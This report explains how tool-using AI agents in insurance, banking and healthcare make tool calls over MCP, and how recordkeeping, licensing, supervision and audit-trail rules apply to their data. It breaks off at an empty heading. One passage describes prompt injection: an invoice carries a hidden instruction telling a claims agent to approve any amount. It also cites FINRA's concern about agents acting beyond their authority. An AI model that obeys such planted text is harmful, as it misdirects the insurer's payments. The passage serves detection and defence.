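# Recordkeeping, delegated authority and disclosure rules for AI agents that use tools in insurance, banking and healthcare

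## How an agent's tool call works and which rules already cover it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to choose and carry out steps toward a goal. A chatbot can answer a question about a car insurance claim, but an agent can also look up the policy, compare the repair invoice with the estimate and pay the claim, because its developers have connected the model to other programs. Each use of one of those programs is a tool call, which is a structured request to read data or take an action.

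Insurers, banks, brokers and hospitals are accountable to regulators for what is done in their name, and most of the rules they must follow predate AI agents. The rules cover what a firm must record and keep, who may act for it and within what limits, and what it must tell its customers.

Good counts of regulated firms that run agents are hard to find, and none of the figures here separates agents that act from other AI. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of the member firms of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, have told it they use generative AI, double the share a year earlier. In December 2025 their most common use was summarizing documents and extracting facts from them, according to *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's yearly oversight report. The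 National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, has surveyed insurers about a broader category that could include an old fraud-scoring model. Its *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 88% of 193 auto insurers and 92% of 93 health insurers used AI or machine-learning models, planned to use them, or planned to explore them.

Three invented cases give the rules something to bite on.

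An insurer's AI agent handles small car claims. It checks the policy and the repair invoice and settles one claim for $4,200, under the $5,000 limit the insurer set for it.

A hospital's agent reads patient charts and summarizes them for clinicians before appointments. Every chart holds protected health information, the identifiable health data that the US privacy law HIPAA covers.

A bank customer uses an AI agent to pay household bills from a checking account. The customer, not the bank, chose the software and gave it access to the account.

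### One tool call, from request to result

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 700 million downloads of its developer kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Automated build systems download these kits repeatedly, so the figures are better evidence of growth than of how many firms use the protocol.

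*Architecture overview* describes how the Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides work among a host, its clients and servers. The host is the AI application that a person uses, and it coordinates the model. Each client inside the host manages the connection to one server. A server is a program that offers tools, often for using an older system such as a claims database. MCP is designed to keep the full conversation with the host and give each server only the information it needs. The claims server therefore receives an instruction to pay without the emails and the model's intermediate steps that led to it.

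A claims handler types a request into the host to settle the $4,200 claim if the invoice matches the estimate. The client has already retrieved the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, a formal statement of the inputs the tool expects. The host gives the model this list along with the handler's request. The model compares the invoice with the estimate, picks a tool named `settle_claim` and writes out the inputs.

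The model itself sends nothing. The host takes its choice and routes it to the right client, and the host can first show the pending call to the handler and wait for approval. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, part of the current specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse. In the language of technical standards SHOULD marks a strong recommendation and MUST marks an obligation, so an insurer can switch the approval step off and still comply with MCP. The client then sends a message like this one, minus a few routine headers:

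```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: settle_claim

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "settle_claim",
    "arguments": {
      "claim_id": "C-20418",
      "amount_usd": 4200
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
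        "name": "claims-assistant",
        "version": "3.1"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `POST /mcp` | An ordinary web request to the server's MCP address |
| `Authorization` | The access token, a credential that shows what the caller may do |
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | The version of MCP in use |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Copies of the method and the tool name, so that a gateway in front of the server can route or block the call without opening the body |
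| `jsonrpc` | The version of JSON-RPC, the general message format on which MCP builds |
| `id` | A number that pairs the server's response with this request |
| `method` | The kind of request; `tools/call` runs a tool |
| `name` (under `params`) | The tool to run |
| `arguments` | The inputs, in the form that the tool's schema prescribes |
| `_meta` | Data about the request: the protocol version, the client's name and version (`clientInfo`) and the optional features the client supports (`clientCapabilities`) |

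Model Context Protocol's *Overview* requires only that the `id` differ from those of the same sender's other unanswered requests, so the sender can reuse number 17 the next day on a different claim. The client reports its own name and version, which the protocol does not verify, and it may leave them out. The body has no standard field for the claims handler, so if the request identifies that person at all, it does so through the access token.

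A separate program, the authorization server, checks who the user is, asks the user to approve the access and issues an access token. The token often carries scopes, which are short labels such as `claims:write` that each name a permission. The client attaches the token to every web request it sends. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this server, and that its scopes cover the call. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) forbids a server to accept a token meant for another system or to pass along the token it receives, so the claims server needs another credential to reach the claims database. That credential is often a service account, a login that belongs to a program and that many users' requests may share. Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's own machine take their credentials from the local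 environment instead.

Once the token passes, the server checks the inputs and sends a payment request to the insurer's claims system. MCP governs only the messages between client and server, and the insurer or its vendor writes the code that sends the payment request. If the payment goes through, the server returns a response with the same `id`, a `resultType` of `complete` and some content, perhaps text with a payment reference. The host passes that to the model, which generates a message to the handler that the insurer has settled the claim.

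The server can also return `input_required`, which means that it needs something more, such as a confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached and a new `id`. The server can also report that the tool failed, for instance because the amount was over a limit. The specification encourages clients to pass such failures to the model so that it can correct its inputs and try again. This is sensible for a mistyped date, but an insurer may not want the model to retry a payment that was over the limit.

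### What the July 2026 version changed

Before the MCP version of July 28, 2026, a client began with a handshake to exchange versions and capabilities with the server, which could then issue a session identifier for the client to attach to each later request. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed both the handshake and the session identifier. Every request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities, so any copy of the server can process it without information from earlier requests. Engineers had asked for this because large services run on many identical machines, and sessions made it hard to spread requests among them.

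The session identifier could also be used to group related calls. The protocol no longer groups them, so a settlement that takes six calls now reaches the server as six separate requests. A server that needs continuity between calls can issue a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary input, and the specification reserves optional fields for trace identifiers. In the car claim, the claim number would link the calls if every tool asked for it.

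Dropped connections are a more practical worry because they can lead to duplicate payments. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a client whose response stream breaks loses the request and must reissue it under a new `id`. If the insurer's system had already paid the $4,200 when the connection dropped, the second request would look new, and the claimant would get $8,400 unless the claims system checked for an earlier settlement.

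The July version of MCP is still current. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) set March 30, 2027 as the target for the next version and plan two releases a year after that. Deprecated features, including MCP's own logging, keep working for at least twelve months. A firm that must keep claim files for several years will probably end up with tool calls in several formats.

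MCP connects an agent to tools, while other protocols connect agents to each other. The best known of these is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and then handed to the Linux Foundation. The insurer's agent could use such a protocol to pass the damage assessment to a repair network's agent, which would make its own tool calls. Each hand-off lengthens the delegation chain, the sequence from person to agent to sub-agent or tool through which authority for an action passes. MCP does not yet handle long chains well. Its maintainers wrote in their August 2026 roadmap that its authorization assumes a person who approves access in a browser. They still plan to develop a standard way to recognize agents that act for an absent user or delegate to sub-agents.

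### Who regulates what

In the United States, different regulators supervise AI agents in these industries, depending on the firm's business. The rules that apply depend on what the agent does.

| Sector | Main US regulators | Main rule families |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | State insurance departments, which coordinate through the NAIC | Licensing of producers (the people and firms that sell insurance); laws on unfair trade and claims practices; rules on the records that examiners review |
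| Banking | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Reserve, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, state banking departments | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E (consumer payments); Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (credit decisions); Bank Secrecy Act (records and reports against money laundering) |
| Securities | Securities and Exchange Commission, FINRA, state securities regulators | Exchange Act Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 (records); FINRA Rules 3110 (supervision) and 2210 (communications with the public) |
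| Healthcare | Department of Health and Human Services, through its Office for Civil Rights and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services; state health departments and licensing boards | HIPAA Privacy and Security Rules; rules on health plans' coverage decisions; professional licensing |

More than one row can apply to the same company. A health insurer's agent that reads medical records to decide a claim falls under both state insurance law and HIPAA, and a bank that sells insurance needs a license for that part of its business.

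In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority share oversight of banks, insurers and larger investment firms. The European Union has added a law specifically about AI, the AI Act, to its general rules on data protection and on the digital resilience of financial firms. The Act classes the use of AI to score individuals' creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance as high-risk. US regulators in these sectors have mostly applied their existing rules instead.

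### Technology neutrality and its limits

The US approach is technology neutral, meaning that a rule applies to an activity in the same way whatever tool the firm uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), also known as Regulatory Notice 24-09, reminds broker-dealers that FINRA's rules "are intended to be technology neutral" and continue to apply when firms use generative AI. The notice adds no requirements and grants no relief from existing ones. It gives the example of Rule 3110, which requires a supervisory system that suits the firm's business, so a firm that reviews employees' messages with an AI tool needs procedures that address the tool's reliability and accuracy. It also notes that the content standards of Rule 2210 cover messages to the public whether a human or a program wrote them. The rules apply whether the firm built the tool or bought it, even as a feature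 of another product.

State insurance regulators take the same position. The NAIC says insurers that use AI remain responsible for complying with insurance law, including its requirements on fairness, accuracy and unfair discrimination. Under the NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023, a template that states can issue as their own, an insurer must obey the same insurance laws whether AI made a decision, contributed to it or played no part. The bulletin also sets expectations for how insurers govern their AI and lists the kinds of information a department may request in an investigation or examination. As of March 2026, twelve states were trying out a common tool that examiners can use to gather that information.

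Under neutrality, if state law requires a prompt and fair settlement of the car claim, the insurer owes the claimant one and cannot excuse a failure by blaming the agent.

Some rules, however, assume a human actor, though not by design. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a firm to assign each registered person to a registered supervisor, and an agent is not a registered person. Under the NAIC's model law on producer licensing, an individual applicant must be at least 18 and pass a written exam, requirements that software cannot meet. A company that wants a license must name a licensed human who answers for its compliance. One can read such rules as banning agents from those roles, as requiring a licensed human to be responsible for each agent, or as not addressing agents at all.

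FINRA leaves room for this view. Its 2024 notice acknowledges that firms may find ambiguity in how the rules apply to their use of AI, and invites suggestions for modernizing them. Its 2025 chapter on generative AI repeats the neutrality principle almost word for word, then suggests that firms consider whether agents' autonomy raises "novel regulatory, supervisory or operational considerations". The risks FINRA lists include agents that act beyond the user's actual or intended authority and chains of reasoning too complicated to trace. According to Almazora, the practices suggested in FINRA's newest report include keeping detailed activity logs, establishing clear authority to shut an agent down, and giving agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A brokerage that followed the last suggestion could not run an agent like the insurer's claims agent.

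Both sides agree that the firm is responsible, but they disagree about how much neutrality settles. It settles nearly everything when a duty falls on the firm and concerns an outcome, such as paying a valid claim on time. It leaves much more open when the duty depends on a particular person's license, identity or judgment, because the firm must then work out which human, if any, fills that role when the model has chosen the step.

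## Which agent data counts as a legal record

The insurer's agent settles the $4,200 car claim in a few seconds and leaves data in several places. The insurer must keep some of that data by law and may delete some of it, but it cannot be sure about the rest.

In this area of law, a record is information in any form that a law obliges a firm to make or keep. FINRA describes a broker's books and records as the documentation and information that firms have to make and preserve under the securities laws and other rules. Because this definition is circular, a firm has to read the rules to find out what its records are.

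Engineers use the terms log, trace and transcript, which have no fixed legal meaning. A log is any data that a system writes about its own operation, such as a line showing that the claims server received a request at 2:02 p.m. and answered in 340 milliseconds. A trace is a set of linked entries that follow one task across several systems. Engineers use traces to find faults and often keep only a sample for a few weeks, so this claim may have no trace. The host keeps the transcript, which is the text that went into and came out of the model: the handler's request, the invoice, the tool calls and their results, and anything else the model wrote.

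Any of these can contain a record. If a log entry is the insurer's only account of the $4,200 payment, an engineer who sets that log to delete itself after 30 days will destroy a legal record, probably without knowing it. The EU's AI Act is unusual because it names logs explicitly. It requires a firm that uses a high-risk system to keep the logs that the system generates automatically. Under the US rules in these sectors, whether data counts as a record depends mostly on what the information is about or what the firm used it for.

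### The tests in each sector

Broker-dealers have the broadest test for which communications count as records. SEC Rule 17a-3 lists records that a firm must create, such as a daily record of purchases and sales and a memorandum of each order. Rule 17a-4 lists records that it must preserve, including all communications it sends or receives "relating to its business as such", even inter-office memoranda (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*). FINRA Rule 4511 adds the records that FINRA's own rules require. The SEC adopted its two rules in 1935 and, according to Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses*, has never clearly explained what "communications" or "business as such" means.

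Rule 204-2, set out in eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, requires advisers to keep written communications about recommendations, advice, orders and the movement of client money. In a few cases, they must also keep supporting documents. An adviser that votes clients' shares must keep any document it created that was "material to making a decision how to vote proxies", and one that advertises its performance must keep the working papers that demonstrate the calculation.

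For banks, the test depends on the activity. Regulation B, the rule on credit decisions, requires a lender to keep the application, any other written or recorded information it used to evaluate the application, and the notice of its decision. The Bank Secrecy Act rules mostly list particular facts to keep. For many funds transfers of $3,000 or more, a bank must keep the sender's name and address, the amount, the date and any payment instructions. The household bills in the third case fall outside this requirement because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act governs them. A bank that reports suspicious activity must also keep the supporting documentation, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network defined in 2007 as all documents or records that helped the bank decide that it had to file.

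Insurers must be able to reconstruct how they handled claims and policies. The NAIC's model regulation on market conduct records (market conduct is the regulators' term for how insurers treat policyholders and claimants) requires a claim file that clearly shows how a claim began, how the insurer handled it and how it ended. New York's version also requires the information an examiner needs to reconstruct how the insurer priced and underwrote a policy. California's claims regulation is broader still and requires the file to hold all documents, notes and work papers that reasonably pertain to the claim.

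HIPAA's documentation rules require a hospital or health plan to write down its privacy and security policies and any actions or assessments that HIPAA requires it to document. Separately, patients have a right to see their designated record set, which includes medical and billing records, a health plan's claims records, and any other records the organization uses to make decisions about individuals. HIPAA does not set how long a hospital must keep a patient's chart, which is mostly a matter of state law.

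### Applying the tests to an agent's data

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Tool arguments and results | Records when the call trades, pays or decides something |
| Retrieved documents | Records when the agent uses them in a credit or claim decision |
| AI meeting summary | Depends on use |
| Discarded draft | Depends on use, and often not a record |
| Prompt | Depends on use for insurers and lenders, unsettled for brokers |
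| Model's written reasoning | Unsettled |
| Model version and system prompt | Unsettled, with a narrow exception for brokers |

Tool arguments and results are the easiest data to classify as records because they show what the agent did. When a broker's agent places an order, the arguments include the security, quantity and account, which belong in the order memorandum. The insurer's `settle_claim` call and the payment reference it returns belong in the claim file. Failed calls can count too. Rule 17a-3 covers orders that a broker never executed, and an examiner reconstructing a claim would probably want to see a refused attempt to pay $6,000.

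These rules mostly specify what information a firm must keep and let the firm choose which file holds it. If the order system already writes a complete memorandum, the broker need not keep the agent's copy of the same facts for that purpose. Under Rule 204-2, advisers also need not duplicate a record that already satisfies another part of the same list. The existing system's record may not be enough, however, if it omits something that only the agent's tool call shows, such as which program placed the order.

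Retrieved documents are usually records already. A repair invoice belongs in the claim file, and a patient's chart is a medical record whether or not an agent reads it. The agent's contribution is to choose which documents to use. If a lender's agent retrieves a credit report and three bank statements and uses them to evaluate an application, Regulation B covers those four documents as the agent read them. A statement downloaded again next year may include corrections, so it may differ from the one the agent read.

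Brokers and advisers increasingly use software to write summaries of client calls. Rule 17a-4 imposes no general duty to take meeting notes, but a summary becomes a communication once a representative emails it to the client. If the representative circulates it to colleagues, it looks much like an inter-office memorandum. A summary that stays unread in the notetaking app is harder to classify. Archive Intel's *What FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Means for AI and Recordkeeping* calls capturing such notes a top priority, but Archive Intel is a vendor in this market, and FINRA's chapter on generative AI sets no separate rule for them. In a hospital, the equivalent is a visit note that software drafts and a clinician corrects and signs, at which point it is the medical record.

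The hospital's pre-appointment summaries are harder to classify, because clinicians use them to make decisions about patients but may never put them in the chart. If the hospital stores the summaries, a patient has a good argument that they belong to the designated record set and that the hospital must hand them over on request. HIPAA's right of access doesn't cover summaries the hospital hasn't stored.

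**Discarded drafts.** Rule 17a-4 covers communications that a firm has sent or received, so a draft letter that an employee deletes usually falls outside it. The firm must still keep approvals of the communications it sends. The rule also names internal audit working papers, so drafts that an agent produces while helping with an audit are more likely to count as records. California's "work papers" could include a draft denial letter that an insurer's agent wrote before the handler decided to pay. Banks have more room to discard drafts, because the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network said in October 2025 that they need not document a decision not to report suspicious activity, and an abandoned draft report seems to be part of such a decision.

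**Prompts.** For insurers and lenders, whether a prompt is a legal record depends on how it was used. A handler's instruction to settle claim C-20418 if the invoice matches the estimate is part of how the insurer handled the claim. A loan officer's prompt that includes the applicant's income contains information the bank used to evaluate the application.

For brokers, the question is whether a prompt is a communication, and Diamond and Sheridan give arguments on each side. One argument for excluding prompts is that a person who types one is issuing a command, as with a search engine or a spreadsheet. Another is that a prompt about, for instance, compliance procedures does not concern the securities business "as such". A third is that Rule 17a-4 expressly mentions inter-office memoranda, which may imply that it leaves out other one-sided messages.

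On the other side, they note that prompts go to a company whose staff may read them, that FINRA already treats a chatbot's messages to investors as the firm's communications, and that a chatbot session looks like a conversation. They also appeal to the purpose of recordkeeping, since prompts can show how carefully an employee worked and a firm that deletes them hides this from examiners.

Some of these arguments are weaker than others. The point about the vendor's staff offers little help to a firm that runs a model on its own machines, and FINRA's position on chatbots concerns messages to the public. The argument from "business as such" is also weaker since *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, decided in February 2026. In that case, a broker argued unsuccessfully that the phrase was too vague to enforce and that it did not cover some of its employees' texts about compliance and outside sales.

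The best argument against retaining prompts is that they resemble search queries when an employee only wants an answer. This argument is much weaker for agents, because a search query changes nothing, while an instruction to an agent can move money. If a manager emailed the same instruction to an assistant, the broker would have to keep the email. If the instruction is to buy or sell a security, Rule 17a-3 already requires a memorandum of it, whatever the prompt is called. But most of the text that reaches an agent's model is not a message from a person. The host automatically assembles the list of tools, the retrieved pages and the earlier results.

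Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some vendors show customers only a summary, so those firms have no full version to keep. If a firm has the full text, the rules on recording the basis of a decision come closest to covering it. An adviser's agent that compares two proxy proposals and writes down why it prefers one has arguably produced a document that memorializes the basis for the vote. In lending, one could argue that the reasoning is information the bank used. However, the official commentary to Regulation B allows a creditor that decides mechanically, using only the items it entered into a computer, to keep only those items.

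That allowance suits a scoring formula, which gives the same result every time the bank runs it on the same inputs. A language model may give different results on the same inputs, so the inputs alone may not show how the bank reached its decision. The model's reasoning text is an imperfect substitute, since it can differ from the computation that produced the answer. No US regulator in these sectors appears to have decided whether firms must keep reasoning text.

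**Model version and system prompt.** The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a firm or vendor places ahead of every conversation, for example that the agent must never settle a claim above $5,000. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to preserve their compliance and procedures manuals, with every revision, and a system prompt full of compliance instructions resembles such a manual. The rule's requirements for reports that review customer accounts for unusual activity are a closer match. A broker that can no longer reproduce such a report because it changed its computer system must be able to produce the parameters that generated the report. For an agent that flags suspicious accounts, those parameters clearly include the model version and the system prompt.

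Outside that use, the best legal basis for treating the model version and instructions as records is insurers' duty to let examiners reconstruct their decisions. An examiner cannot work out why an insurer's agent charged one driver more than another in March without knowing which model and instructions the agent was using at the time. A firm that requests a vendor's model by a general name, and lets the vendor change which version that name refers to, may not be able to find out which one it used.

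### What regulators suggest and what they require

FINRA's December 2025 chapter on generative AI says that firms "may want to consider" continuing to monitor prompts and outputs. This monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting", and tracking which model version the firm used and when. For agents, FINRA adds that firms might consider how to track actions and decisions. The purpose is to check that the tool works as expected, and the passage does not classify the logs as books and records. Failing to store prompts does not by itself break a rule.

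In its newest report, FINRA suggests detailed activity logs for agents. It also warns, in a passage Almazora quotes, that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of agents that work with little human validation.

Others tend to state the suggestion more firmly when they repeat it. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the same passage as part of FINRA's "expectations" for governance, testing and monitoring. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, writes that neither the SEC nor FINRA has said whether a prompt is a record, but that legal advisers are telling firms to classify their prompt and output logs as business records anyway. He suggests that firms treat AI interactions tied to customer information as records by default. Risk Management Magazine's *Defining the Discoverability and Privilege of AI-Generated Materials*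 (2026) gives businesses in general the same advice. This advice is a lawyers' precaution, not law. It can become binding indirectly, though, because FINRA requires brokers to enforce their own written supervisory procedures, so a broker whose procedures promise to keep every prompt has to keep them.

Recordkeeping duties are clearest for what reaches the customer. A chatbot's output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on its audience, and each category has its own review and retention requirements (Plyler, 2025, *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*). A panel of securities lawyers and compliance staff noted in July 2026 that neither the SEC nor FINRA has a retention rule specific to AI (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms*).

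The SEC may change the brokers' test. It put two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda for October 2026, and one would clarify or remove "business as such", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the main trade group for US brokers, goes further in *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today's Communications Practices*, asking the SEC to limit retention to client-facing communications that substantively concern investment advice or transactions. Under that test, brokers would no longer have to keep most internal prompts, but they would still have to keep order memoranda, which Rule 17a-3 requires separately. The current wording applies until the SEC adopts a change.

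### Should a firm keep everything?

The simplest way to handle this uncertainty is to keep every prompt, output, tool call and draft. Whether data counts as a record often depends on how it is used later, and when an agent writes a summary, nobody knows whether a clinician will rely on it. The firm also cannot reliably regenerate what it deleted, since the same model may answer differently the second time and the vendor may have retired it.

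Firms have also been penalized for keeping too little. The SEC's cases over "off-channel" communications, in which brokers' and advisers' staff did business by text message on apps that their firms did not archive, led to more than $2.2 billion in penalties, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. An employee who uses a personal chatbot account to draft a compliance procedure creates much the same problem, because the firm adopts the result without knowing how the employee got it.

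It is unclear how much that history still matters. Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC under its current leadership is unlikely to bring expensive cases over unsaved prompts. ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), a statement from the trade group for investment funds, calls the earlier penalties vastly disproportionate and praises the SEC's chairman for changing course. But a broker must keep most communications for at least three years, so a message from December 2026 will still be on file in late 2029, under the next administration.

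Privacy is the most serious objection, above all in healthcare. A transcript of the hospital's agent at work copies long passages from patients' charts into a second place that the hospital has to protect and may have to search when a patient asks for records. For brokers, Saurack points to the SEC's amended Regulation S-P, which requires a firm to notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorized access to their data, including at a vendor. Every stored transcript that contains customer data adds to what a thief could take. European data protection law goes further and prohibits a firm from keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so the chance that a transcript might be useful one day is a poor reason to keep it there. The usual reply is to restrict access and mask identifiers, which helps, but masking works badly when the record has to show the identity of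 the patient or account.

Lawyers worry more about litigation. Courts treat prompts, outputs and usage logs as electronically stored information, so an opponent can demand them, according to Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* (2026). They may not be privileged either. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge held in February 2026 that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered documents someone had generated on a public AI platform, according to Baker Donelson's *Your AI Prompts May Be Discoverable*. An agent's transcript can be embarrassing in ways an email seldom is, for example if the model's reasoning includes a possible denial on grounds that the insurer would never have approved.

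Deleting agent transcripts gives a firm limited protection. Once a firm expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant material, and lawyers already advise adding prompts, outputs and drafts to the notices that tell staff what to keep. A vendor may also have a copy. The transcript might even help the firm by showing that the agent checked the right documents and that a handler approved the payment.

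Trade groups object most strongly to the cost. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* objects to the expense of storing, processing, reviewing and producing "vast quantities of low-value data". SIFMA is arguing for a lighter rule and is discussing communications in general, but agents probably make the problem worse. A handler who once wrote two lines in a claim file now leaves a transcript of many pages. Storage is cheap, but people or other software still have to review the material and find the right page when an examiner asks. Treating all of it as a required record also makes an ordinary technical fault more serious, since the SEC, according to SIFMA, applies its recordkeeping rules under strict liability, with no allowance for good-faith efforts to comply.

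Most arguments for keeping everything only justify not deleting things too early. A firm can keep the facts of each action for the full legal period: the instruction, the documents the agent used, the arguments and result of each consequential call, any human approval, and the model version and system prompt. It can keep full transcripts for a shorter time, and extend that when a customer complains, a lawsuit seems likely or someone relies on a draft. Brokers have the least room to do this with prompts, because they still don't know whether the SEC would treat prompts as communications. Until the SEC says otherwise, it is safer for brokers to keep every instruction a person gives an agent about the firm's business for the full period, and to be less strict about keeping text the software assembles for itself.

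## What an audit trail must show

An audit trail is a lasting, time-ordered account from which a reviewer can reconstruct who did what, when and to which record. For the $4,200 car claim, the reviewer might be a state examiner who picks claim C-20418 out of a sample a year after the insurer paid it. A firm can keep every tool call its agent made and still be unable to explain a payment if the evidence sits in several systems that share no identifier, or if nobody stored a fact the examiner needs.

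### What the rules require

The most exact requirements for audit trail contents apply to health record software. The Department of Health and Human Services runs a certification program for it, and hospitals that don't use certified products can lose some of their Medicare payments. The program's audit criteria, at 45 CFR 170.315(d), rely on ASTM E2147, a standard for healthcare audit logs. Each entry must show the date and time, the patient, the user, the data involved and the type of action, such as changing, querying or copying. The software's clock must follow a network time standard, so that timestamps from different machines are consistent. Users must also be able to produce a report for a chosen period and sort it by any of these fields.

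These criteria may be removed, because in December 2025 the department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would eliminate more than half of the program's criteria, including privacy and security criteria. A hospital should check which audit criteria still apply before it relies on a vendor's certificate.

Even when fully met, the criteria cover only the record system. When the hospital's agent retrieves a chart, that system logs a query by whatever account the agent uses. The log doesn't show that the text went to a language model or that the model's summary left out an allergy.

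The HIPAA Security Rule applies to the hospital itself. Its audit controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic protected health information. Unlike the certification criteria, it doesn't list the fields to record, but it covers more systems. The agent's host and the MCP server both handle chart text, so the hospital has to record activity in both, as well as in the record system.

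HIPAA also requires the hospital to review those records regularly, under 45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D). Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million in 2017 after someone used a former employee's login to open patient records for a year undetected. Reviewers usually look for odd patterns, such as a clerk who opens a neighbor's chart. An agent that prepares summaries opens every chart on the next day's schedule, so one chart it should not have opened hardly stands out. To find it, a reviewer would have to compare the charts the agent opened with the appointment list, which is much easier if each log entry includes the appointment.

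SEC Rule 17a-3 requires a broker's memorandum of an order to show, among other things, the terms, the account, the times at which the firm received and entered the order, and the person who entered or accepted it for the customer. If the customer entered the order on an electronic system, the firm can note that instead. The rule has no matching notation for an order that the firm's own software initiated.

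Claims rules specify what an examiner must be able to learn from an insurer's records. California's regulation, for example, requires a file detailed enough for an examiner to reconstruct the pertinent events and their dates, and to determine what the insurer did. The insurer must also record when it received, processed and sent each material document. A list of payments would not be enough, because the examiner must be able to follow an invoice from arrival to settlement.

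New York also has a rule for banks, insurers and other firms that its Department of Financial Services licenses, with an exemption for smaller ones. Under 23 NYCRR 500.6, a firm must maintain systems that can reconstruct "material financial transactions", and audit trails that help it detect and respond to harmful cybersecurity events. Both duties depend on the firm's own risk assessment. The regulation doesn't define "material". One $4,200 payment is small for an insurer, but the insurer would struggle to argue that a system paying thousands of such claims a month handles no material transactions.

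The cybersecurity half of the New York rule may matter more for agents. A repair shop could hide a sentence in its invoice telling the agent to approve any amount, an attack known as prompt injection. In a log of payments, the result would look like an ordinary settlement. To detect the attack or find other claims it affected, the insurer needs the invoice text that the agent read.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the developer and by the firm that uses the system. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include, among other things, when each use began and ended and which input led to a match, so it does not specify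 fields for an AI system that a bank uses to score loan applicants.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep the logs that are under its control. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the firm that uses the system. Financial firms keep these logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. If a bank rents its scoring agent from a vendor, the bank and the vendor may each hold only part of the audit trail.

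The EU AI Act's duties for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance were due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to postpone the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. The duties wouldn't cover the insurer's car claims agent in any case, because the Act's insurance category doesn't include car claims.

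### What MCP provides

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification's only advice on auditing tool calls is a line on its tools page recommending that clients "Log tool usage for audit purposes". It doesn't list what a log entry should contain. The same page requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs, but none of these requirements concerns logging. This is reasonable for a general protocol, since a server that looks up the weather hardly needs an audit trail, but it means an insurer has to design its own.

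MCP's Logging feature is of limited use for an audit trail. A server can use it to send the client diagnostic messages, for example that a database connection failed. According to Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), the server may send these messages only when the request asks for them, and they must not contain personal identifying information, such as the claimant's name. The client may store or discard them.

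The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol have deprecated its Logging feature and may remove it on or after July 28, 2027. The protocol's *Deprecated features* page for Python developers notes that the feature has no replacement within the protocol. Developers should instead write to the server's own error output or use OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for collecting traces and other data about running software. The insurer loses little, because the Logging feature could never have held a complete account of a settlement.

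The more useful change concerns traces. The July version reserves three fields for trace context, the identifiers that let separate systems tag their entries as parts of one task. The main field, `traceparent`, holds a value like this one:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first part of a `traceparent` value is the format version. The long second part identifies the whole task, and the third identifies the step that made this call. The last part holds flags, and `01` means that the caller may have recorded its own part of the trace. If all six calls in a car claim settlement carry the same long identifier, the insurer can group them, which it can no longer do by session. However, Model Context Protocol only prescribes the format of the trace fields and doesn't require clients to send them.

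### Why a trace is not an audit trail

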